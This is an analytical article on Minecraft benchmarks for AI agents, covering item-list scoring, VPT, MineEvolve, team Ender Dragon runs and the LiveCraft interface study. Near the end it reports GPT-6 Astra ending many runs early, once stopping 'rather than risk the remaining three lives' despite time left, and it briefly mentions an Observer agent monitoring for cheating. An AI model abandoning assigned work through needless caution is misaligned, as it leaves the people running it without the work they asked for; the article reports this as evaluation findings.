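The published success rates for the 262 items run from 100% to 0.5%. About a third of the items are at 100%, including all the wooden tools, and 16 are below 10%. The agent made an enchanted book in 3% of games and rabbit stew once in 200 games. If the true rate for rabbit stew is 0.5%, the chance of making it at least once is 63% in 200 games and only 39% in 100, so a shorter test could easily have ended with 261 items. The success rates average about 69%, so with one game per item the agent would obtain about 181 of the 262 on average.

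The list is also repetitive. Boats, doors, fences, fence gates and stairs each appear in six kinds of wood and take up 30 of the 262 places. The agent succeeded every time with five of the woods but in only 10% of games with jungle wood. The recipes are the same, but jungle trees grow only in certain regions and the agent seldom reached one. A low success rate can therefore mean that an item's materials are rare on the map, even if the item is simple to make.

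### Why the margin over VPT is hard to interpret

Zhu and colleagues present their 67.5% success rate on ObtainDiamond as an improvement of 47.5 percentage points over VPT. The two agents faced very different problems, as the table shows.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | *Ghost in the Minecraft* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Screen picture | Game picture | Screen picture | Text; scripts use distance readings and nearby blocks |
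| How it acts | Keyboard and mouse | Simplified controls | Keyboard and mouse | Structured actions |
| Block breaking | Normal | Made easier | Normal | Made easier |
| Human material | About 70,000 hours of video, plus labelled recordings | None | 2,541 hours of recordings | Recipes, wiki text and a language model |
| Practice in the game | About 27 years of play | Up to 100 million steps | None | Enough to store plans |
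| Time limit per game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.01%, as listed by Zhu and colleagues | 0.7% | 67.5% |

VPT had to recognise a tree in a small, blurry picture, walk to it, aim, and hold the mouse button down for three seconds. In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, a script finds the tree from distance readings taken in every direction, and a path-finding routine walks there. The log then breaks much faster because the researchers had raised the digging speed, largely following the DreamerV3 set-up. VPT crafted items through a series of precise mouse movements, while the script uses one call. Zhu and colleagues did deny their agent one obvious advantage by letting it mine only visible blocks.

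Both evaluations used a ten-minute time limit. Zhu and colleagues write that VPT had 20 minutes and that they chose a stricter limit, but Baker and colleagues report ten-minute games for VPT.

Zhu and colleagues also compare the computing used for training, reporting 6,480 days of graphics-processor time for VPT and none for their own agent. This leaves out the computing used to train GPT-3.5, which was already trained when they built their agent. The comparison is fair as a measure of how much computing a new team would need, but it is less informative about how efficiently the two methods learn.

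If an agent must complete 20 equally hard steps, it needs to succeed at each step about 92% of the time to finish in 20% of games, and about 98% of the time to finish in 67.5%. Scripts that never miss a block or drop an item in the wrong square could plausibly account for much of that difference. Nobody ran VPT with the scripts, or GPT-3.5 with a controller as good as VPT's, so the experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from better planning and how much from easier controls.

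### From JARVIS-1 to MineEvolve

Later agents combined a language model's plans with a controller that plays from the screen. JARVIS-1 (2023) stores plans that worked and passes each step to STEVE-1, a learned controller in the style of VPT that follows short instructions. Its developers reported a diamond pickaxe in 12.5% of attempts, five times VPT's rate. Zhu and colleagues list 50% for the same item, but their agent used scripts and had no time limit.

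*MineEvolve* (2026) provides a more recent and better controlled comparison. It tests several agents on the same 70 technology-tree tasks, with the same time limit and random worlds. The agents start with nothing. They see the game's picture and also receive their position, health and inventory as data.

The study's new agent, also called MineEvolve, uses STEVE-1 as its controller and learns from its failures as well as its successes. After each sub-goal, it records what changed, what went wrong and whether it was stuck. It turns successes into reusable "skills" and repeated failures into "remedies". For example, if the agent keeps walking near a block without picking anything up, the remedy might be to clear the way or take another route. When it gets stuck again, it keeps the finished part of its plan and rewrites the rest.

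The table gives MineEvolve's success rates, in per cent, with five different language models as the planner, from the weakest overall to the strongest.

| Tasks (number) | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden (11) | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Stone (10) | 91 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 95 |
| Iron (16) | 51 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| Gold (7) | 9 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
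| Redstone (6) | 29 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 36 |
| Diamond (7) | 11 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Armour (13) | 22 | 23 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| All (70) | 48 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 55 |

Wooden and stone tools are close to solved for this kind of agent, but success rates drop sharply from iron onwards. The choice of language model matters much less than the item's tier. Switching from the weakest planner to the strongest raises the overall success rate by under 7 points. The system around the model makes a bigger difference. With GPT-5.5 as planner, DEPS succeeds in 32% of attempts, JARVIS-1 in 44% and MineEvolve in 55%. STEVE-1 without a planner succeeds in 7%.

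Grouping tasks can hide weak spots. The study classes gold tasks as "easy", along with wood and stone tasks, and reports an average success rate of 77% on the easy tasks with GPT-5.5. The success rate on gold tasks alone is 17%, lower than on any of the four groups the study classes as hard.

MineEvolve improved with experience, but slowly. The researchers let it collect skills and remedies for 400 games, then froze its memory and tested it on tasks it had not practiced. Its success rate rose from 9% to 16% on diamond tasks and from 40% to 53% on iron tasks. Detailed records of what had happened were also important. When the agent learned only whether each sub-goal had succeeded or failed, it averaged 27% on the hard groups, compared with 37% for the full system.

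The rate below 20% on diamond tasks in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become worse since 2023, when Zhu and colleagues published a rate of 70% for diamonds. The newer study's diamond tasks include making and repairing tools, and its controller has to walk, aim and dig by looking at the picture. Agents with a tool interface have gone much further, and a team of agents that Faldor and colleagues ran in October 2026 killed the Ender Dragon.

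### What an item list can and cannot measure

An item list has several strengths as a test. The game keeps the inventory, so nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The technology tree gives partial credit, since an agent that reaches iron has got further than one that stops at stone. Late items require long sequences of correct actions, which short tasks don't test. Differences in success rate are informative when the interface, time limit and number of attempts stay the same, as they did for most of the agents in the *MineEvolve* comparison.

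The inventory does not record how an item got there. Hafner and colleagues noticed that VPT without its practice stage occasionally picked up iron it had not mined or smelted, either because it found ingots in chests or because a creeper blew up the rock nearby. In the VPT experiments, the agent that started from random behaviour got its sticks by breaking leaves, so it skipped the logs and planks that sticks normally require. Over many games, lucky finds like these add to item coverage just as planned work does.

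The list of items obtained also leaves out what happens afterward, so an agent that picks up a diamond and walks into lava a second later still gets credit for the diamond.

The 262-item list also covers only the Overworld. Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, told Scientific American in 2025 that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target than obtaining a diamond.

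## Measuring progress by finishing the game

Killing the Ender Dragon takes a player through all three dimensions, and the 262-item list covers only the Overworld. An agent that knows every Overworld recipe still has to survive the Nether, find a buried stronghold and defeat a dragon that heals. Fan and colleagues included the task in MineDojo in 2022 and called it a moonshot. When Faldor and colleagues reviewed language-model agents in October 2026, the long tasks researchers had reported still centred on the Overworld technology tree and typically ended with diamond tools.

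Killing the dragon is a clean test in that the game records the kill and an agent is very unlikely to manage it by luck, as it might when finding iron ingots in a chest. But pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that never chops a log and to one that dies with the dragon almost beaten.

### Partial credit

One remedy is to score the steps along the way. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a "Kill Ender Dragon" task with 24 milestones. The first ten run from a log to a diamond. The other 14 cover diamond equipment, obsidian, a flint and steel to light the portal, netherrack (the common rock of the Nether), blazes and Endermen and the items they drop, an Eye of Ender, end stone, and finally the dragon. Agents don't have to reach them in exactly that order.

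A simple count of these milestones can rank agents wrongly. An agent that casts its Nether portal from buckets of lava needs no diamond, so it can skip five of the 24: diamond ore, the diamond itself, the diamond pickaxe, the diamond sword and mined obsidian. It could kill the dragon with 19 milestones, while an agent that collected everything and then lost the fight would have 23.

The steps also differ greatly in difficulty. The ground in the End is made of end stone, so a player can collect some soon after arriving. An agent with 23 milestones may therefore have only just started the dragon fight. In the run by Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, that fight took up about half of the run.

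### Four agents and one paragraph of instructions

Faldor and colleagues put four agents, each controlling its own player, into the same randomly chosen survival world on Easy difficulty. All four ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model at the time. The agents received the standard Mineflayer library, its pathfinding plugin, some general instructions and a one-paragraph objective to defeat the Ender Dragon.

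The agents received no advice about the game, no route, no ready-made skills and no assigned roles. They divided the work themselves, using the in-game chat and shared notes, and wrote and debugged every program they ran.

Minecraft server commands can give a player any item or kill any creature, so a team that had them could "win" in seconds. None of the agents' programs used these commands. The programs could control only the agent's own character and could not write files or start other processes. A fifth agent, the Observer, monitored the session for cheating, and the researchers checked a sample of the logs by hand. Neither found any cheating. The researchers could pause or stop the run from a live dashboard but had no reason to.

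The team of four agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had written 2,783 programs, or about one every two minutes and 20 seconds per agent, and 22% of them had ended in an error. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* (2026) gives an estimated cost of around $520 in tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models, or about 19 cents per program.

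The players died 605 times, mostly to monsters, which is an average of once every 11 minutes for each player. A lone player who lost all their equipment that often could hardly make progress. In a team, someone else can pick it up, and Faldor and colleagues list recovering each other's items among the team's main strategies. Deaths also don't undo anything the players have already built or opened, such as a finished portal.

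### From the fortress to the dragon

The table shows when the team reached the main points on the route, in hours and minutes.

| Milestone | Time since the start | Time since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Nether fortress | 2:57 | 2:57 |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 | 0:09 |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 | 1:11 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 | 6:26 |
| Entry to the End | 13:33 | 2:50 |
| Last healing crystal destroyed | 26:34 | 13:01 |
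| Dragon killed | 27:14 | 0:40 |

The first four hours went quickly, but the next six were slower, probably because a player needs so many Eyes. Each of the portal's twelve sockets has a one-in-ten chance of already holding an Eye, so a typical portal needs about 11 more. Making those takes 11 pearls and six blaze rods, not counting spares for the Eyes that shatter. An Enderman or a blaze drops its item only about half the time, so the team could expect to fight more than 20 Endermen and about a dozen blazes.

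The agents then had to find the stronghold, which they did by triangulation from thrown Eyes. If two Eyes leave the points (x₁, z₁) and (x₂, z₂) at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the distance from the first point to the place where their lines cross is

s = [(x₂ − x₁) sin θ₂ − (z₂ − z₁) cos θ₂] / sin(θ₂ − θ₁).

Suppose the first throw is at (0, 0) and the Eye moves 4 blocks along the z axis for every 3 along the x axis. The player walks to (500, 0) and throws again. This time the Eye moves 3 blocks along z for every 1 along x. The lines cross at (900, 1200), which is 1,500 blocks from the first throw.

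The method is sensitive to small errors when the two lines are nearly parallel. In this example they differ by about 18 degrees, and misjudging the second angle by one degree moves the answer by more than 70 blocks. A person who judges the angle by eye can easily be off by that much and may need a third throw. A program that reads positions as numbers is much less affected and can do the trigonometry in one line of code, so this part of the route suits an agent that plays by writing code.

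The agents were far less suited to the fight, which lasted nearly 14 hours, about half of the run. The dragon has 200 points of health, and a crystal within range restores two points a second, so a dragon close to death can recover completely in under two minutes. A full-strength blow from an iron sword removes 6 points if it hits the head and only 2.5 anywhere else. Players who attack the body while a crystal is healing the dragon have to land four such blows every five seconds just to stop its health from rising.

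The crystals therefore have to be destroyed first, but they sit on pillars that rise as much as 40 blocks above the island, and iron bars surround two of the crystals. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents eventually worked out that they could stack dirt to reach them. A player does this by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. The climb is slow and leaves the player exposed to the dragon, which can knock them off and smash through the dirt. A fall of 23 blocks kills an unarmoured player. Anyone who dies in the End respawns in the Overworld and has to return through the portal.

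A destroyed crystal stays destroyed, however, so the team could lose many players for each one and still make progress. About 95% of the team's time in the End passed before it destroyed the last crystal. The dragon died 40 minutes later.

### The help the agents had

The most important limit that Faldor and colleagues acknowledge is the interface. Mineflayer gave the agents information that players can't see, including the dragon's internal state and buried blocks, and the pathfinding plugin planned routes around obstacles, which people do by eye. The researchers write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

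Playing on Easy difficulty also helped. Hunger cannot kill a player on Easy, and a blow that removes 10 health on Normal removes only 6, so a player with 20 health and no armour dies after two such blows on Normal and four on Easy. The team died 605 times on Easy and would probably have died more often on Normal, though nobody has run it there.

Gemini 4 Argon had also learned a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, so Faldor and colleagues describe the run as a test of whether a general-purpose coding agent can turn such knowledge into working programs and teamwork. It does not test whether the agent could master an unfamiliar game.

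One limit worked against the agents. The server restarted six times and interrupted play each time.

### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first "end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents" using only the standard Mineflayer library, with no world scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by humans. The conditions matter because two community projects cited in the paper had already reported killing the dragon.

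In the first, by a group called AI Bengineering, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty by calling 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The run is dated 15 September 2026, a month before the DeepMind paper. In the second, by R. Malde, a planner worked with another model that chose the actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, with a fixed seed used by speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible. Malde created the project's public repository on 20 September.

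The Peaceful run was a much easier version of the task. Almost nothing attacks the player, and a fixed seed lets a developer know the map in advance. However, blazes and Endermen don't appear in Peaceful, which cuts off the usual supply of the blaze rods and ender pearls needed to make Eyes of Ender. A well-chosen seed may get around this, since players have found rare worlds in which the End portal already holds all twelve Eyes. In such a world, an agent could skip most of the work that took the DeepMind team from the third hour to the eleventh.

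AI Bengineering's result is harder to rank. Its agent faced stronger monsters and had no teammates to recover its items, so its task was harder than the DeepMind team's in those two respects. But it also had more help, because a high-level tool can do in one call a job that a Gemini agent had to program for itself. How much more depends on what each of the 37 tools does. A tool that moves the bot to a given spot adds little to Mineflayer with its pathfinding plugin, but one that runs a whole fight would do much of the agent's work.

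The DeepMind team therefore has a good claim to the first reported win by agents that wrote all their own game programs on top of a public library, in a world that nobody had scouted, but not to the first win by any AI agent. Even this narrower claim depends on what counts as human help, since people wrote Mineflayer and its pathfinder specifically for Minecraft. If someone wrote a complete dragon-killing script by hand, the game would record the same advancement, but the programmer would deserve the credit for the strategy.

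### GPT-6 Astra and the creeper

In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. Astra played through ordinary computer use, operating the game as it would any other program. Vals AI ran the test independently of OpenAI and streamed it on Twitch, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Astra reached the Nether and collected six blaze rods at a semi-automatic blaze farm it built, a structure that makes it easier to kill blazes as they appear. It then got three ender pearls by killing several Endermen in a warped forest, a part of the Nether where they are common. Afterward, it put its rare items in a chest at its camp, next to the bed that served as its respawn point.

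A creeper walked up to the camp and exploded, destroying the chest and the bed. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026) quotes Vals AI's commentary, which called this "the most expensive creeper explosion". A broken chest drops its contents on the ground, where a player who notices at once can save them, but Astra discovered the loss only later.

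For several hours afterwards, Astra did nothing but grow potatoes, while viewers of the stream urged it to continue the adventure. IT之家 reports that it repeatedly reminded itself to carry important items and never again leave them in an unprotected chest. It also became wary of green objects and mistook sugar cane for a creeper, though at one point it recognized the plant as sugar cane.

Tom's Hardware describes the model as apparently "sad and defeated" and compares the episode to a human loss of motivation. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was responding to its own notes. A language-model agent chooses each action partly from its earlier notes, and after the explosion those were full of warnings. Growing food near home is a sensible response to such warnings, and each hour of farming adds more, similarly cautious text. Nobody has tested this explanation on Astra, though,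 and IT之家 says researchers are still debating whether the model was imitating an emotion or had simply failed to keep pursuing its goal.

The article in Tom's Hardware also says, too strongly, that losing the bed effectively reset the game to zero. Beds work as respawn points only in the Overworld and blazes live in the Nether, so the explosion cannot have damaged the blaze farm. An agent that re-equipped itself could have replaced six rods fairly quickly.

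The loss also came earlier on the route than the coverage suggests. Six rods make twelve portions of blaze powder, enough for a typical portal. But each Eye also needs a pearl, and Astra had only three. It was about eight pearls short before the creeper arrived, and it still had to find the stronghold and fight the dragon. The explosion would not have lowered Astra's score on a milestone count, because an agent keeps credit for obtaining a blaze rod even if it later loses the rod.

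AI Bengineering's agent killed the dragon in the run dated 15 September, a day before Tom's Hardware wrote that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. The Tom's Hardware claim may still be true among agents that play without Minecraft tools. The title of Malde's project, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that its planner was also Astra. If so, the same model was part of a system that beat the game on Peaceful difficulty within days of losing everything to a creeper.

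The DeepMind and Vals AI runs don't show that Gemini 4 Argon is better at Minecraft than GPT-6 Astra, because the set-ups differ too much. The Gemini agents received the world as exact data, while Astra had to operate the game like an ordinary computer program. There were also four Gemini agents, which played for a combined 109 hours even though their run was much shorter. The team had four inventories and its members often rescued each other's equipment, so it was far less vulnerable to the loss of a single chest.

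### One win in one attempt

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and say that it cannot show how reliably their set-up succeeds. Let p be the chance that the same set-up kills the dragon in a new random world, which is also its chance of winning on the first attempt. The usual 95% standard rules out a value of p only if that value would make the observed result less than 5% likely. One win therefore rules out only values below 5%, so a set-up that fails 19 times out of 20 could have produced this result.

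If a set-up wins all of n independent attempts, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of

0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all won | Lowest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the low side. A two-sided interval splits the risk between the two sides, and its lower end for one win is 2.5%.

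The 5% is a lower bound, and the true rate may well be much higher. Someone who initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after one win, estimate the rate at two thirds on average and be 95% sure that it is above 22%. With only one attempt, these figures depend heavily on the starting belief, and someone more sceptical would end up with lower ones.

More runs would settle the matter fairly cheaply. If each used as many tokens as the first, it would cost $520, so ten runs would cost about $5,200 and 59 about $31,000.

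The winning run is stronger evidence because it was the first launch the researchers tried. If a set-up wins 5% of the time, developers who keep trying until they succeed have a 64% chance of at least one win within 20 attempts. If they publish only the win, readers will think the set-up is much better than it is. Faldor and colleagues avoided that problem within their own project, but some selection remains across the field, because a group whose first launch fails is less likely to write a paper about it. If ten groups each had a 5% chance of winning on their first attempt, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did.

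The same caution applies to failures. Astra also made only one attempt, which lasted 141 hours, and one failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%.

Without a time limit, a win is even less informative. Minecraft lets players who die try again in the same world as often as they like, so an agent that makes any lasting progress may eventually finish the game. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of finishing in each hour of play has a 75% chance of finishing within 27 hours and a 95% chance within 60. To compare agents, researchers would need to report how often each one finishes within a stated number of hours.

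One run can still show that something is possible. Three reported wins, with different models and set-ups, show that a language-model agent can keep to a plan for long enough to kill the dragon, which was reasonable to doubt before September 2026. How often each set-up would succeed is still unknown.

A long run also provides many observations of smaller events. This one gives a single observation of whether the team finishes, but 2,783 observations of whether a program runs without an error. The 22% error rate is therefore fairly precise for this team in this world, and so is the rate at which its players died.

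### Children beat the dragon too

The AI researcher Joseph Suarez has made a different objection, that children beat the dragon. They do, which counts against treating the DeepMind run as superhuman, especially as skilled people finish in a small fraction of 27 hours. The objection is stronger because of the help the agents received. A child has to spot the Enderman, judge the jump and aim the bow from the picture on the screen, while the agents had to do almost none of that because they used Mineflayer.

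Faldor and colleagues do not dispute the point about the screen, but they emphasize keeping a coherent plan across thousands of dependent steps for more than a day. In their view, complex software engineering and business tasks demand the same kind of prolonged coding and coordination. Children's success has little bearing on this claim, because children don't finish the game by writing and repairing 2,783 programs. The run is good evidence that a team of agents can finish it this way at least once. It would be better evidence of planning if the agents had died less often, since a team that can die 605 times can get through a badly planned fight by persistence.

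## How the interface and the clock change the result

The Gemini and Vals AI runs differed in too many ways to show how much the interface matters. Measuring its effect requires having the same agents attempt the same tasks through different interfaces, which Xie and colleagues did with LiveCraft in November 2026.

### Tasks and scoring

LiveCraft has 79 tasks. Eight are survival stages, each prepared separately, from wood and shelter to the dragon fight. In the Nether stage, for example, the agent is given equipment and a lit portal and has to return with blaze rods and ender pearls. In a ninth task, the "mainline", the agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to kill the dragon.

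The other 70 tasks are maps that Minecraft players have built and published. They fall into ten categories. Parkour maps are courses of difficult jumps. In dropper maps, the player falls down a tall shaft and steers to land in water. The map aMAZEing has three hedge mazes, the largest 39 by 39, each with a hidden exit button. Other maps are escape rooms, block-pushing puzzles and arenas with waves of monsters. The default set of 29 tasks consists of the eight stages, the mainline and two maps from each category. Videos show full-score playthroughs of each of these 20 maps, so all can be finished.

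A separate program, the verifier, reads the player's inventory, position and advancements directly from the game and records each checkpoint when the agent first reaches it. A stage has 7 to 15 checkpoints, the mainline has 76, and the score is the percentage reached. Each map is worth 100 points. One combat map, for example, awards five points for every wave of monsters the agent reaches before its first death. A task counts as solved only if the agent gets full marks. Dying doesn't lower the score, but 50 deaths end the attempt (200 on the mainline). Agents have two hours for each stage and two or three for each map, measured in real time.

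### Three interfaces, two clocks

The three interfaces are the screen, Basic tools and Macro tools. The 26 Basic tools replace screenshots and key presses with text reports and small actions. With one call, the agent can walk to a point up to 64 blocks away, but it cannot dig or build a bridge on the way. Other calls mine a single visible block within reach or craft one recipe. The tools also keep a map of what the agent has seen and let the agent save notes.

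The 48 Macro tools do much more per call. `collect_block` finds a given kind of block, even behind rock, travels to it, mines the requested number and picks them up. Other tools craft an item and everything it requires, locate the stronghold, or attack the dragon when it lands. Between calls, background routines feed the player, move it away from monsters and protect it from falls and fire.

Xie and colleagues adapted the Macro tools from a version of AI Bengineering's toolkit dated 15 September 2026, the day that group's agent killed the dragon. That agent therefore probably had ready-made routines for the fight, whereas the Gemini agents had to write their own.

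The researchers tested each interface with a real-time clock and a turn-based clock, which makes six settings. They used four models: Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, and GPT-6 Astra. Astra ran in OpenAI's coding program Codex and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so small differences mean little.

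### Main results

The table gives each model's average score on the eight survival stages, out of 100.

| Setting | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real-time | 27.7 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| Screen, turn-based | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Basic tools, real-time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 |
| Basic tools, turn-based | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 |
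| Macro tools, real-time | 95.5 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| Macro tools, turn-based | 95.5 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 87.2 |

With the screen in real time, no model solved any of the 29 default tasks, though Claude Opus 5.5 solved three of the other 50 maps. The interface affected scores more than the choice of model did. The best and worst models were 19 points apart with the screen in real time, while switching from the screen to Macro tools raised every model's score by at least 67 points. GLM-5.3-flash scored lower than Claude Opus 5.5 in all six settings, but comparing GLM's score with Macro tools (94.2) to Claude's with Basic tools (51.2) would make GLM look like a much better player.

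The screen agents earned most of their points early in the survival route. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 10 of the 13 checkpoints for stone tools and food, but only 2 of 15 for iron tools. No model reached any checkpoint in the last two stages, opening the End portal and fighting the dragon. Three models scored 50 on the search for the stronghold by crafting and throwing Eyes of Ender, which they could do without travelling, but none of the three reached the stronghold.

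The Macro tools helped much less on the community maps than on the stages. In real time, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 10.8 on the 20 default maps with the screen, 28.4 with Basic tools and 39.6 with Macro tools. Moving from Basic to Macro tools added 11 points on the maps, compared with 48 on the stages. The other three models gained less than 4 points on the maps. This makes sense, since a routine that smelts iron doesn't help in a hedge maze. A high score with Macro tools is evidence about survival play, but only weak evidence about how an agent would handle a different kind of task.

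In real time, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 25 of the 76 mainline checkpoints with the screen, 37 with Basic tools and 68 with Macro tools. With Macro tools and a turn-based clock, it reached 73 and killed the dragon, which no other mainline run did in any setting. That run still doesn't count as solving the mainline, because it missed three other checkpoints.

### Slowing and pausing the world

In the real-time screen setting, the models took 14 to 45 seconds on average to choose each action. Claude Opus 5.5 responded about 188 times in a typical stage. VPT, which acts 20 times a second, makes that many decisions in under ten seconds. This slowness is one possible explanation for the low scores.

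To test that explanation, Xie and colleagues also ran the stages at half and quarter speed. Averaged over the four models, the stage score was 20.6 at full speed, 24.5 at half speed, 24.6 at quarter speed and 24.2 with the world paused between actions. The models' slowness therefore lowered their scores by a few points, but no model solved a stage at any speed.

However, the test's time limit counts real hours, including the time a model spends thinking while the game is paused. Pausing therefore gives an agent more time to think but much less time to play. Paused runs averaged only 3 to 19 minutes of game time, compared with 23 to 107 minutes for real-time runs. GLM-5.3-flash averaged 3 minutes, barely longer than the 2.3 minutes that VPT's hired players typically needed to make stone tools. A fairer test of thinking time would let paused agents play for as many game minutes as the others.

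Single runs add more uncertainty. DeepSeek's stage average fell by 6.7 points when the world paused, but its score changed on only one of the eight stages. On that stage, which covers stone tools and food, it reached 10 of 13 checkpoints in real time and 3 with the pause. A second attempt at that stage might have reversed the result.

Pausing the game lowered the four models' combined death rate from 10.5 per hour of game time to 5.7. The real-time deaths were unevenly spread, with three DeepSeek runs accounting for 150 of the 385. GLM's death rate rose with the pause, but its paused rate is based on about five deaths.

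The pause helped far more when the agents had Basic tools. It raised the four-model average from 40.7 to 68.1, and each model solved between two and five of the eight stages. Part of that rise came from Astra, which stopped early less often, but the other three still gained 21 points on average. Extra time helps an agent that knows what is around it and can carry out its decisions. An agent can use the pause to plan a retreat if a text report lists a creeper six blocks to the north, but not if it has missed the creeper in a screenshot.

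With Macro tools, pausing made little difference on average. The background routines already feed and protect the player while the model thinks.

Some community maps need reactions that no model could manage in real time. A fall of 100 blocks takes about three seconds in Minecraft, so an agent that needs 14 seconds to respond has to plan its whole descent before it jumps. On the six default maps with parkour, droppers or timed combat, the models averaged at most 5 points in every real-time setting, even with Macro tools. Pausing the game raised the average to 11.2 with Basic tools, but the screen agents averaged only 1.9. On the 14 slower maps, Basic tools raised the real-time average from 9.6 to 28.0, and pausing added nothing.

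### Screenshots, text and tool calls

Basic tools change both what an agent observes and how it acts. To separate these two effects, Xie and colleagues tested other combinations, all with the world paused. The table gives the average stage scores.

| What the agent receives | How it acts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
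| Screenshots and player's state | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Text only | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots only | Basic tools | 32.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Text only | Basic tools | 81.0 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 45.2 |

In the second row, each screenshot came with a line of text giving the player's position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block under the crosshair. Every model improved. Some of this information, such as the health bar, was already in the picture, so part of the gain probably came from the models no longer having to extract it from the image. The text also added information that a screenshot doesn't normally show, such as coordinates and the contents of a closed inventory.

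Replacing the pictures with text helped three of the models even more, which suggests that seeing was a serious bottleneck for them. But Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well from text alone as from pictures alone, and much better from pictures with the added line. Xie and colleagues infer that Claude gets something from the images, such as the layout of the terrain, that a list of blocks doesn't convey.

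The effect of the action interface depended on how the agents observed the game. Giving them tool calls instead of a keyboard and mouse raised the four-model average by less than 2 points when they worked from screenshots, but by about 30 points when they worked from text.

Suppose an agent wants a log 3 blocks east and 4 blocks south. If it receives text and acts through a keyboard and mouse, it knows exactly where the log is but has to turn the camera by the right angle, hold the forward key for about a second, aim at the trunk and hold the mouse button. A small error at any step can make it miss. If it receives text and acts through tools, it copies the coordinates into a "walk" call and then a "mine" call, and the tools handle the movement and aiming. If it receives screenshots and acts through tools, it has to give the log's position in the image. If it mistakes a dark patch of leaves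 for the trunk, the tool will mine the leaves, however precise its control is.

The agents with screenshots and tools saw the game through a spectator's camera, with a substitute for the usual health and item display, which may have hurt their performance. The pattern also does not hold for every model, since GLM-5.3-flash gained only 0.1 points from tool calls when it worked from text.

### Does memory explain the rest?

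Screen agents made most of their progress early. In real time, they earned 13.1 of their final 20.6 stage points in the first quarter of a run and only 3.5 in the second half. Agents with Basic tools gained 12.6 points in the second half. Xie and colleagues see the screen agents' slowdown as a sign of poor long-term visual memory, since Basic tools keep a map and notes while a screen agent has to remember what it has seen.

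Some runs fit this explanation. On one stage, GLM-5.3-flash died underground, lost its equipment and spent the rest of the run looking for where it had died, even though the world was paused while it thought. On another, it worked out which way the stronghold lay but lost its bearings among the trees after dark. It died 11 times, and even at its closest it was still at least 800 blocks away. In aMAZEing, it came within three blocks of an exit button but never pressed it.

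The evidence is still indirect, because nobody gave a screen agent the map and notes without the other tools. Later checkpoints are also harder, so an agent with poor aim would stall too. The researchers had an AI model label the main cause of each failure. Of the 64 screen runs on the stages, it labelled 14 as "lost", 15 as poor control and 23 as stopping early. On the community maps, where a memory problem would show most clearly, getting lost was the most common cause, with 51 of 160 screen runs.

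### Why GPT-6 Astra stopped early

Astra had the lowest average on the default tasks with the screen in real time, at 7.3 out of 100. It often gave up. It ended 108 of its 168 runs on the stages and default maps itself, after a median of 15 minutes, and 63 of those scored zero. It ended all 16 of its screen runs on the stages, the longest after 56 of the 120 minutes. On a dropper map it died twice and then wrote that it had "stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives", although unused lives earn no points and it had more than an hour and a half left.

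On the mainline, Astra quit after 31 minutes with 6 of 76 checkpoints when it had Basic tools and played in real time. With the same tools and a turn-based clock, it played for the full ten hours and reached 33, while the other models reached between 30 and 45. A tester who saw only the first run would badly underestimate what Astra can do.

Xie and colleagues conclude that Astra scores low because it stops early, and that it gets as far as the other models when it keeps playing. This is convincing for the tool interfaces but less so for the screen. At quarter speed, three of Astra's eight stage runs lasted the full two hours, yet it averaged 16.6, while the other models scored between 22.9 and 34.0. It also played the turn-based screen version of the mainline for all ten hours and scored 15.8, close to two of the other models but far below Claude's 40.8. Since screen agents gain little in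 the second half of a run, playing longer would probably have raised Astra's screen scores only modestly.

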